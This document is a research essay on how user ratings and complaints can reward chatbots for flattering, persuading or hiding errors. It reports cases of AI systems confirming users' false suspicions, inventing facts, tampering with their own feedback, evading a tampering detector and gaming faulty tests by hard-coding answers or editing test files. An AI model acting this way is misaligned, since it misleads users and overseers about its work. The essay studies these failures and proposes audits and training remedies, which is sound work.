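Sharma and colleagues say that a person loses power over her situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. They look for the risk of each. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulating her. If Claude agrees based only on her account, it may distort her beliefs. If she asks which of them is in the right and takes the answer as settled, she has handed over a value judgement. If Claude writes the message that ends the relationship and she sends it unchanged, she has handed over an action.

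The researchers mainly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what a person values or did next. They compare this potential to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls the treatment and much of the information and so could mislead the patient, whether or not that ever happens.

These are the approximate frequencies, from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it:

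| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements handed over | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions handed over | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each of the three risks is severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

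In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude more often agreed too strongly with what users already thought than invented false information, which it rarely did. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them and asked whether they were crazy. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as evidence. The users then returned with more elaborate suspicions, and Claude confirmed those too.

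### How Anthropic classified the conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool, to study 1.5 million conversations. Language models process the text, and people see only statistics and summaries of groups of conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%.

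A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each risk. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: distress, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it and treating it as an authority. When it rated a risk moderate or severe, it looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message she had sent. Finally, it described what happened in each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone.

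To check Opus 4.5's ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations from a different source, which users had shared with Anthropic by clicking a thumbs button. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%.

The check is a weaker test of how often the model rates a harmless conversation as severe, because the researchers had deliberately chosen many severe examples. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases it found. The first filter also missed about 12% of the moderate and severe conversations in a test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the frequencies as precise.

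### Who gives a thumbs-up

For the ratings, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up in each category with the share across all the rated conversations, which served as the baseline:

| | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
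| Value judgements handed over | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions handed over | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Users rated risky conversations higher in every subject area, but ratings fell when they had recognised the harm. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, got a bad reaction, and came back to write that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

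Users who had adopted a false belief wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some then ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected, and most showed no regret. These users have no reason to object, because as far as they know the chatbot told them the truth. Their thumbs-up looks the same in the data as a thumbs-up for a correct answer.

In about 480 of every million conversations in the December sample, the model found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in about 180 it found signs of a harmful action. The kind of harm that users rated favourably was therefore more than twice as common as the kind they rated badly. Both figures are probably too low, because the model could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

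### What the ratings can and can't establish

The researchers' category definitions probably explain part of the pattern. Their instructions describe a severe risk of distorted beliefs as one in which the user "rarely if at all pushes back". If a user argues with Claude, her conversation is therefore likely to be classified as milder, and she is presumably also less likely to click thumbs-up. Similarly, the model identifies harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret something seldom praise it. The researchers could reduce this overlap by classifying only Claude's messages.

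The result for value judgements is the weakest. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed example of this harm to test the model meant to detect it, and the model detected none in the December sample. The low ratings for this group may therefore come from conversations that don't belong in it.

The researchers name other limits. A rating applies to the whole conversation, so a user may be thanking Claude for something else it did. They also can't know how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply, which she might have liked even more. A high rating for a directive answer also doesn't prove that Claude manipulated anyone, because people may want someone else to decide. Anthropic stresses that users ask for these answers, with questions like "what should I do?", and usually accept them with little resistance.

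A wish to defer is a good explanation for many of the actions users handed over to Claude. Someone tired of a dispute with her landlord may be glad to send a letter she didn't write, and may never regret it. The wish to defer explains false beliefs less well, because a person who asks whether her colleagues are plotting against her wants reassurance or the truth, and presumably wouldn't choose to be wrong.

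The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because it was gradual and the people giving feedback may have changed. One possible explanation they suggest is that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so users submit fewer ratings about those. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and another 400 are about simple failures, halving the failures raises the risky share from 2% to 2.5% without any change in how the chatbot handles personal questions.

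### A preference model that was nearly neutral

Anthropic does not train Claude on raw thumbs ratings alone. Like other developers, it uses a preference model (the reward model in RLHF). Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would reward the risky behaviour.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a risky answer, for example by asking the chatbot to confirm a claim, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of increasing size, as in the best-of-N method discussed earlier. The share of risky replies among those selected barely changed as the samples grew.

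The test suggests that a preference model with broader aims can remove much of the bias in users' own ratings, but it does not reduce the risky behaviour. If 40% of the replies to a question give a verdict on someone's marriage, a neutral preference model choosing among four replies picks a verdict 40% of the time. A model that avoided verdicts whenever it could would pick one less than 3% of the time, when all four replies contained one.

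The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes classified two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer who trained against this classifier might get a chatbot that adds the phrase without changing its advice.

### How a chatbot could weaken objections

A chatbot can suppress a complaint by persuasion only if it convinces the user that a wrong answer is right and she stays convinced until she no longer has a practical chance to object. It weakens her later objections only if it also changes how she treats other answers, for instance by getting her used to accepting them unchecked.

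The later effect could be larger because it would apply to every error she encounters afterwards. In the example that illustrated the complaint formula, people noticed 40% of the errors and sent 500 justified complaints. Suppose those are the figures for one month. If growing trust reduces the share noticed by a twentieth each month, then after a year people notice about 22% of the errors and send 270 justified complaints a month. The developer sees a 46% improvement, although the system makes as many mistakes as before.

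No study has tested this whole sequence. Recent evidence covers each step, but it is much stronger for persuasion within one conversation than for lasting effects.

### How well listeners detect false claims

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Thousands of people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

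The AI models moved people's views by about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, moved them by 8.3 points. Among people who started out opposed to the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model.

The models seem to have won by giving more information. Their messages averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A reader who gets 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, including the time she needs to read the rest and reply.

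She apparently doesn't use those seconds to separate true claims from false ones. An automatic fact-checker checked the claims against information on the web. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If users are equally poor at spotting false claims in a chatbot's explanation of a bill, an incorrect explanation would prevent nearly as many complaints as a correct one.

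But these participants were listening to an argument about public policy from AI models that the researchers had instructed to persuade them. A customer who disputes a charge knows what she bought and has a reason to check the answer closely. The paid checkers in the earlier experiment on training for approval also had a reason to check closely and still accepted many wrong answers, so a motive helps only if the person is able to check.

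An older experiment comes closer to a system that defends a wrong decision. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), researchers had an AI system misclassify true and false news headlines. Its false labels alone made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less. When the system also gave a deceptive explanation, the effect grew by about 45% for false headlines and 42% for true ones.

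The labels had a larger effect on true headlines than on false ones. A chatbot may therefore make a customer doubt good evidence, such as her own record of a payment, more easily than it could make her believe a false statement. The experiment used headlines about events most people have no personal knowledge of, so the effect on a customer's own records would probably be smaller.

A system might be more persuasive if it adapted its arguments to each person, as the therapy chatbot adapted its advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another, by Hackenburg, found only small gains. The argument here doesn't depend on large gains from tailoring, because the AI models in the policy experiments needed only to supply more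 information than a listener could check.

### How long persuasion lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policy proposals again, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

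A user clicks a thumbs button during or just after the conversation, when she is most convinced. Someone who complains months later has had time to change her mind, if she can still complain by then. Persuasion should therefore distort ratings more than it distorts formal appeals, and a system trained on ratings is rewarded before the persuasion wears off.

The follow-up measured the effect of occasional conversations about a few political questions. A person who discusses her suspicions with a chatbot every evening might renew the effect each time, but Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen it. In the Claude study, risky conversations about beliefs usually escalated as they went on, but the study did not track users from one conversation to the next.

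### Reliance and the habit of checking

Chatbots could also reduce objections by making checking seem unnecessary, without arguing for anything. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's recommendations too much weight and check them too little. It also reports experiments in which people repeated an AI system's biases when they later judged cases without its help. People who had picked up a system's biases would be poor at catching the resulting mistakes, because they would make the same ones themselves.

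*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes measuring reliance on AI as the fraction of steps it saves a person, compared with doing the task without it. People with higher scores generally understood the task less well. This fits the idea that reliance weakens judgement, but people who understand a task poorly may also hand over more of it from the start.

The habit may reinforce itself. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that people overestimate how much AI will help them, use it more as a result, and then become worse at estimating the benefit because they have felt the effort it saves. If so, a user may not learn from experience when to stop trusting the system.

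Asking the chatbot to check itself doesn't restore an independent check. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term belief offloading for cases where people leave both forming and maintaining their beliefs to an AI system. Their paper is conceptual, but the Claude conversations seem to contain examples. Some users who believed they had a cosmic mission treated each new confirmation from Claude as independent evidence, and often cited answers from other AI systems as further support. Signs of actual harm were also more common among people who treated Claude as an authority or had become attached to it, and those people would presumably find Claude hardest to contradict.

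Checking less can also be reasonable. Suppose checking an answer takes time worth $2 and catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs the user $100. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check saves her $4 on average, so it is worth doing. If the system improves until only 1% are wrong, a check saves 80 cents, so she sensibly stops. Errors have fallen by four fifths, but complaints may fall almost to zero because nobody is looking for the remaining errors.

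She is better off than before, and her judgement may be as good as ever. But if a later update raises the error rate back to 5%, she has no reason to start checking again until a mistake does visible damage, so complaints stay low when the developer most needs them. Developers who treat falling complaints as evidence of improvement would judge the first change correctly but not the second.

### Persuasion that corrects errors, and users who still object

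A persuasive system can also improve people's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite later work by Costello and others in which AI convinced people to believe conspiracy theories. In the policy experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Whether a persuasive system leaves people with truer beliefs depends on what its developer instructs it to argue for and rewards it for.

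Some complaints are unfounded. A customer who disputes a correct bill may withdraw her complaint after a good explanation, and everyone benefits. But if a chatbot talks 100 people out of complaining and only 80 of them had correct bills, it has helped 80 people understand their bills and cost the other 20 money. Only checking the bills would show how many people were in each group.

Users still object in many cases. People complained publicly about GPT-4o's flattery within days, though the ratings had favoured it. In the Claude study, users rarely pushed back in conversations about beliefs or moral verdicts, but did so somewhat more often when Claude told them what to do. In Hackenburg's experiments, more than half of the people who initially opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to an AI model.

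AI can also help people object to others' decisions, as with the patient who used an AI tool to write appeal letters to her insurer. Someone who relies heavily on such a tool may write fewer letters herself but still contest more decisions. Reliance is most dangerous to people's ability to contest decisions when the system they consult about an error also made it, or learns from the same ratings as the system that did.

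Whether people object also seems to depend on what happens after the conversation. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages had seen someone react badly. A customer with a false booking will find out at the restaurant. But the distorted beliefs in the Claude study were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, which a user can seldom verify. Someone who believes that her colleagues are conspiring against her can take their denials as further proof. Complaints should therefore reflect a chatbot's mistakes about bookings much better than its mistakes about other people's motives.

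## Proposals for using complaints as feedback without rewarding their absence

Random audits can show an institution whether falling complaints mean fewer errors. They don't depend on people noticing errors or objecting to them, so they can expose every form of complaint suppression. Other proposals change the reward a system receives in training, or what an institution has to count and publish. Each blocks only some forms of suppression.

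### What an audit can detect

Take again the 100,000 decisions that illustrated the complaint formula. Of these, 5,000 are wrong and 500 lead to justified complaints, but the institution knows only about the complaints. Suppose it picks 1,000 decisions at random and auditors find 50 errors. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points either way.

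Justified complaints then halve to 250, and auditors find 52 errors in a new sample of 1,000. The estimated error rate has risen by 0.2 points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 2.1. If errors had halved, the rate would have fallen by 2.5 points, so fewer errors can't explain the whole fall in complaints. The best estimate is that suppression explains all of it, though within the margin of error, errors could have fallen by as much as a third, with suppression explaining the rest.

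If errors halved, the second group of auditors would find about 25, and two audits of this size would show a statistically significant fall about 84% of the time. They would detect a fall of one fifth, from 5% to 4%, only about 19% of the time. To detect that reliably, the institution would have to check about 6,700 decisions in each audit. If only 0.5% of decisions are wrong, it would have to check about 9,400 in each audit to detect even a halving reliably. For rare harms like those of the therapy chatbot, it can sample more heavily from the users most at risk and weight the results to correct for this.

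Auditors can also ask the people affected by the errors whether they noticed them. In the example, people noticed 20 of the first 50 errors. If they noticed only 10 of the 52 in the second audit, the system is probably hiding errors or persuading people that they aren't errors. If they still noticed about 20, something is discouraging them from objecting. The audits are too small to show a drop in objections directly, because they would include only about five people who objected the first time and two or three the second.

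An audit finds few errors for the work it takes. Auditors found 50 errors by checking 1,000 decisions, while the original complaints pointed to 500. Complaints are therefore still the better way to find errors, although audits give a better count of them.

### What audits cost and whose judgement they rest on

If checking a decision takes ten minutes, auditing 1,000 decisions takes 167 hours, about four weeks of one person's work. The audit's precision hardly depends on how many decisions the institution makes, so the same 167 hours would be enough for a system that makes ten million. A small institution spends much more audit time per decision it makes. Having three people check each decision independently raises the total to 500 hours.

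Several checks may be necessary because auditors disagree and make mistakes. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that answers questions about a bank's refer-a-friend bonuses. Three members of the support quality team reviewed each answer, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Reviewers flagged errors in 139 of 1,025 answers (13.6%) because the reviewing software had corrupted currency symbols that were correct in the agent's original answers. In the example above, a similar fault would have raised the measured error rate from 5% to nearly 20%.

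The researchers also compared the human reviewers with an AI judge. The judge missed 103 substantive errors that the reviewers flagged, and caught 40 omissions of required information that they missed. It saw only the evidence available to the agent, whereas the reviewers saw the customer's full records. An auditor's verdict therefore depends on the available evidence as well as the auditor's care. AI judges may have other biases, such as the one Don-Yehiya and colleagues found against answers written with the user's objection.

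Auditors who use the same systems every day could also lose the habit of checking, like the chatbot users in the previous section. An institution can measure this by planting decisions it knows to be wrong. If auditors catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real ones.

The institution can game an audit by choosing lenient auditors or excluding difficult types of case from the sample. A well-meaning developer can also make an audit unreliable by using its results as a reward signal. The question-answering models that learned to convince human checkers were trained on a proxy for those checkers' verdicts. A developer who wants to train on audited decisions should therefore measure progress on a separate sample, with different auditors, and keep those results out of the reward.

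### Asking about a reply the system did not give

Audits reveal suppression after it has happened. Changes to training try to remove the reward for it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from the fact that a system's action can affect the feedback on that same action. Their method, decoupled approval, works as follows:

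1. The system draws two possible actions independently, using the same probabilities for both.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. A supervisor scores the other, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the scored action more or less likely, and ignores the one the system carried out.

Suppose a chatbot can give a useful reply that deserves a score of 1 or a flattering reply that deserves 0. Flattery puts the user in a good mood, which adds 3 to whatever she rates next. Under ordinary training, the flattering reply gets 3 and the useful one gets 1. Under decoupled approval, if the chatbot flatters half the time, the good mood adds an average of 1.5 to both scores. The useful reply then gets 2.5 and the flattering one 1.5, so training favours the useful one.

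Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. Tampering meant changing that stored feedback by more than a fixed amount.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
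| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval. Because each approval score already covers an action's later consequences, training maximises only the next score, and the agent gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, leaving the same 6% as in agents whose training gave them no reason to tamper. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, much as the booking chatbot used subtler steering to get past its filter.

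The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network trained on the true score, so its approval was far more accurate than a customer's would be. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions, which they call self-aggrandizing, raise their own scores in particular.

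For a chatbot, decoupled approval would mean asking the user to rate another possible reply instead of the one she received. This should work against flattery or a goodwill credit that makes her kinder to every reply. It would not stop false booking confirmations, because a user who can't check the booking will rate "your table is booked" above an admission of failure, whichever reply the chatbot sent. A chatbot could also game the method by telling users that cautious answers are a sign of incompetence, which would raise the ratings of its own bold replies and lower those of the alternatives.

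### Giving no credit for changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

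score of action a = value of a, with the delicate part set to its state under the default

Designers can hold the delicate part at its starting state, assume a rule for how it normally changes, or simulate what would have happened under a trusted system.

Suppose a customer has received a wrong bill, and there is a 60% chance that she will complain. A chatbot can reduce this chance to 5% either by correcting the bill or by persuading her that it is right. An ordinary objective of reducing complaints rewards both replies equally, and persuading her is often easier. If the developer treats her opinion of the original bill as delicate and holds it fixed when predicting complaints, persuasion leaves the predicted chance at 60%, and only the correction lowers it.

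In the paper's simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him, while one that gets no credit for moving him takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short path, so it still responds to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

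Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated news recommender, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method had similar accuracy and took less than 15% longer to train. It slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it, because even random recommendations altered their interests. Removing the incentive to influence people therefore protects them only if the system's ordinary behaviour does them little harm. A support chatbot might still write confidently because customers find confident replies clearer, and that confidence might discourage justified complaints.

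The method addresses persuading and pleasing. It could also cover hiding if the designers based the default on a customer who knew the facts. But it requires estimating what the person would otherwise have thought, which experiments generally can't establish over several steps without further assumptions. It also withholds credit for a good explanation of a correct bill, so the developer would have to reward that separately. A company could game the method by choosing which attitudes to protect, for example customers' political opinions but not their willingness to complain.

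### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Developers can also adjust ratings they know are biased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a penalty for agreeing with the user that is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic, while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty addresses attempts to please the user, but it could miss praise like GPT-4o's, which didn't endorse any belief the user had stated.

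A penalty on agreement can also make a model worse at using justified objections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable if it stops updating its answers when users give it good reason to. This would be a serious loss for a developer who learns from complaints. A chatbot that never gives way to a customer who says her bill is wrong avoids sycophancy but ignores its best evidence of a billing error.

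*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps unreliable feedback but labels each training example with a description of how reliable its feedback is. When the model is in use, the developer tells it that a highly reliable monitor is evaluating it. In one of two small experiments, the training reward favoured agreeing with users about arithmetic, and the model trained with labels was less sycophantic than one trained directly on the same reward. A company could label thumbs-up clicks from users who had no way to check the answer. That might reduce the reward for hiding errors and persuading users, but only if the company knows which ratings are unreliable and the model applies the distinction to new situations.

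### Rating the chatbot after the outcome

A false confirmation earns a good rating only while the user believes it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore let raters see what happened before they give their rating. Because exposing real people to bad purchases would be costly and unethical, they simulate the consequences in training:

1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot for advice and decides what to buy, if anything.
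2. Another model, which they call a world model, works out the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature she needed.
3. The customer learns the outcome and then rates the chatbot.
4. Training uses this later rating.

A customer's immediate rating depends on what she expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence, while the simulated outcome depends on what she bought and not on how the chatbot described it. The world model that simulates the outcome can be wrong, but the chatbot can't add to its errors by exaggerating.

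In the main experiment, customers chose among three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but customers had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase without the required feature as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $400 when a suitable product was available for $300 scored 0.75. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while this measure of real benefit fell below zero. When it was trained on ratings given after the outcome, both rose, and the benefit ended above zero. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other chatbot said that none did.

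They report that the method also improved real benefit and satisfaction in an online study with human participants. The method mainly addresses hiding and persuading, and it suits facts that come to light soon, such as a missing feature or a table that nobody reserved. It helps little with a chatbot's claims about other people's motives.

A chatbot could still game the ratings by avoiding outcomes, as the booking chatbot did when it talked a customer out of a film festival. To catch this, the simulation would have to show her that she could have attended by booking elsewhere. A chatbot could also learn to exploit places where the world model is too optimistic. If the world model assumes that promised refunds always arrive, promising one will earn a good rating even if nobody pays it.

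### Rewarding claims that someone can check

A developer can leave the customer's reaction out of the reward. Stoianov and colleagues trained the bank's support agent on whether evidence supported its statements. An AI checker first broke 2,760 replies written by human staff into 8,680 factual claims. It compared each claim with the bank's documents and customer records, and found full support for 74.8%. About half of the unsupported claims concerned missing or incomplete customer data. Editors and programmers used the list of unsupported claims to fill gaps in the documents and give the agent better access to records.

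The supported claims then served as a guide to what a complete answer should contain. Leaving out some smaller terms, the reward was

reward = p × (0.3 + 0.7 × c)

where p is the extent to which evidence the agent had looked up supports its claims, and c is the extent to which its answer covers the staff's supported claims, adjusted for whether it meets the customer's need. A fully supported answer that covers half of the points earns 0.65. A complete answer with only half its claims supported earns 0.5, and a fully supported answer that covers none of the points earns 0.3.

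The agent exploited the simpler rewards that the researchers tried. When they rewarded only supported claims, it gave short, evasive answers and left parts of the question unanswered. When they rewarded only coverage, a judge flagged 76.7% of its answers for unsupported claims or broken rules. With an early reward that combined both, the agent almost stopped consulting the company's documents, so the researchers added a small bonus for looking up the relevant sections. Doubling the bonus increased the share of flagged answers from 26.7% to 30.7%, perhaps because the agent could then reach the maximum reward with a weaker answer.

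In a nine-day test with real customers, the researchers compared the final agent with the same model trained only to imitate a stronger model's answers. The two settled similar shares of conversations without staff, 84.4% for the final agent and 82.2% for the imitator. But assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitator's, and critical errors in 0.9% of the final agent's conversations and 3.1% of the imitator's. A judge preferred the answers of another version, which had learned to write more like the company's staff, in 74.2% of decided comparisons with the final agent. Yet that version settled fewer conversations without staff (78.6%) and made critical errors in more of them (2.8%).

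An eight-day randomised test then compared the agent with the bank's old rule-based bot, with about 17,500 conversations for each. The agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without staff, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Stoianov and colleagues warn that closure, like containment, isn't the same as resolution. But customers also came back less often within 48 hours (28.9% compared with 34.1%), and experts found errors in 9.3% of the agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. The test compared complete systems, so the difference can't all be attributed to the training.

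Rewards of this kind discourage agents from hiding information and from persuading customers with false statements. They also reduce the incentive to please, because flattery adds no supported claims. But they depend on accurate evidence. If the bank's database contains a wrong bonus amount, an agent earns full marks for repeating it to a customer who knows better. The company should therefore send complaints that contradict its records to someone who can correct them, rather than treat them as misunderstandings of a supported answer. An agent could also game the reward by selecting true facts that together leave a false impression, especially on questions where the staff's replies don't show what is missing.

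### A way to report that the task is broken

Checking the booking chatbot's claims would have stopped it from inventing reservations, but the tool would still have failed. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether AI systems will report a broken task if they have somewhere to send the report. The study gave eight models from five developers nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests, some of which rejected correct programs. Cheating meant writing the expected answers directly into the program or editing the test files.

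Gomez gave the models a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, both or neither. Each model attempted each problem five times under each condition, which makes 45 runs per model and condition, or 360 for each row:

| Condition | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
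| Written policy | 9.7% | No tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The models solved about as many problems as before. Of 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault. Reading the models' visible reasoning and code comments revealed the fault in 38.2% of the runs in which the models had the tool, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%.

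The models could always have mentioned the fault in their submitted answers, but they seldom did. They raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or comments in 44.3% of all 1,800 runs, and in their answers in 11.8%. These figures include a further condition with only a brief instruction not to cheat. People also notice errors without objecting. The instructions that came with the tool told the models that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so Gomez can't separate the tool's effect from that of the advice. All nine problems came from one benchmark.

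A reporting channel mainly addresses hiding, because it lets the system report a fault instead of concealing it. The booking chatbot could use it to send the tool's error message to an engineer, who could repair the tool for every later customer. The study did no training, however, and training on customers' ratings could teach a system to ignore the channel, just as it taught the booking chatbot to break an explicit rule. Gomez also expects habits that training has strongly reinforced to be harder to redirect.

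Rewarding reports would counter this pressure but would also encourage false ones. A system could call every hard task defective, just as Cursor's Composer avoided risky edits by asking questions. The reports in this experiment don't suggest that models were giving up. The model that reported most often, in 53.3% of its runs with both measures, solved as many problems as before. But it had nothing to gain from a false report. Gomez cites experiments in which competing AI agents filed false reports to eliminate rivals. A developer who rewards reports should therefore do so only when someone has confirmed the fault.

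### Rules for institutions

Training changes do nothing about an insurer or a benefits office that makes appealing difficult. A rule for these institutions could treat each upheld appeal as an error found, and compare the total with the number of errors that an audit implies. The three ways of halving complaints in the original example then look different:

| | Upheld complaints | Errors expected in an audit of 1,000 | Share of errors found through complaints |
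|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Error rate halved | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Share noticed halved | 250 | 50 | 5% |
| Share objected to halved | 250 | 50 | 5% |

Suppressing complaints lowers the share of an institution's errors that are found, even though it leaves the institution with fewer complaints to deal with. Measuring this share therefore addresses every form of suppression that keeps people from objecting, including deterrence. It also avoids the weakness of Medicare's star ratings, which an insurer could protect by conceding a case before it reached the independent reviewer. Under this measure, a concession would count as an error found.

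The share of errors found is easy to game if it is used alone. Suppose the institution wrongly refuses another 1,000 people and reverses all of those refusals on appeal. It has now found 1,500 of 6,000 errors, which raises its share from 10% to 25%, although 1,000 more people had to appeal to get what they were owed. A regulator would also have to look at the error rate, which has risen from 5% to 6%, and decide which reversals count, since an institution could grant unfounded appeals to raise its total.

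In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes rules for both companies and governments. These would give people affected by an AI system an impartial second look at its decisions, with published timelines, access for reviewers and "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules". Abiri also recommends public rulebooks with a log of changes. These proposals could be combined into a published record of appeals, showing how many were received, their results, how long they took and what the institution changed because of them.

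Such a record would show when a company pays people who complain but doesn't fix the fault, for example if it settled 188 complaints about the same billing fault and changed nothing. Publishing the number of appeals would also fill the gap in the figures American health insurers now publish. A company could game the record by listing trivial changes or dividing one fault among many categories. Auditors can test a claimed change by checking whether the same error still occurs.

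The reviewer should be someone who did not make the decision and doesn't gain from upholding it. She should reach her own view before she reads the system's explanation, since a persuasive explanation could mislead her as it misleads customers. These rules protect people who appeal from careless reviews like those that British benefit claimants complained of, but they do nothing for people who never appeal. To cover them, an institution could mix randomly chosen decisions with the appeals and have the same reviewers check both. Appeals often come with new evidence, however, so reviewers may be able to tell them apart.

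Fair procedures can reduce complaints without reducing errors. Abiri cites research by Tom Tyler, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get an understandable explanation that shows neutrality and respect. This is good for claimants who were correctly refused, but those who were wrongly refused may also accept the decision after a courteous hearing, and the institution would need an audit to learn how many did.
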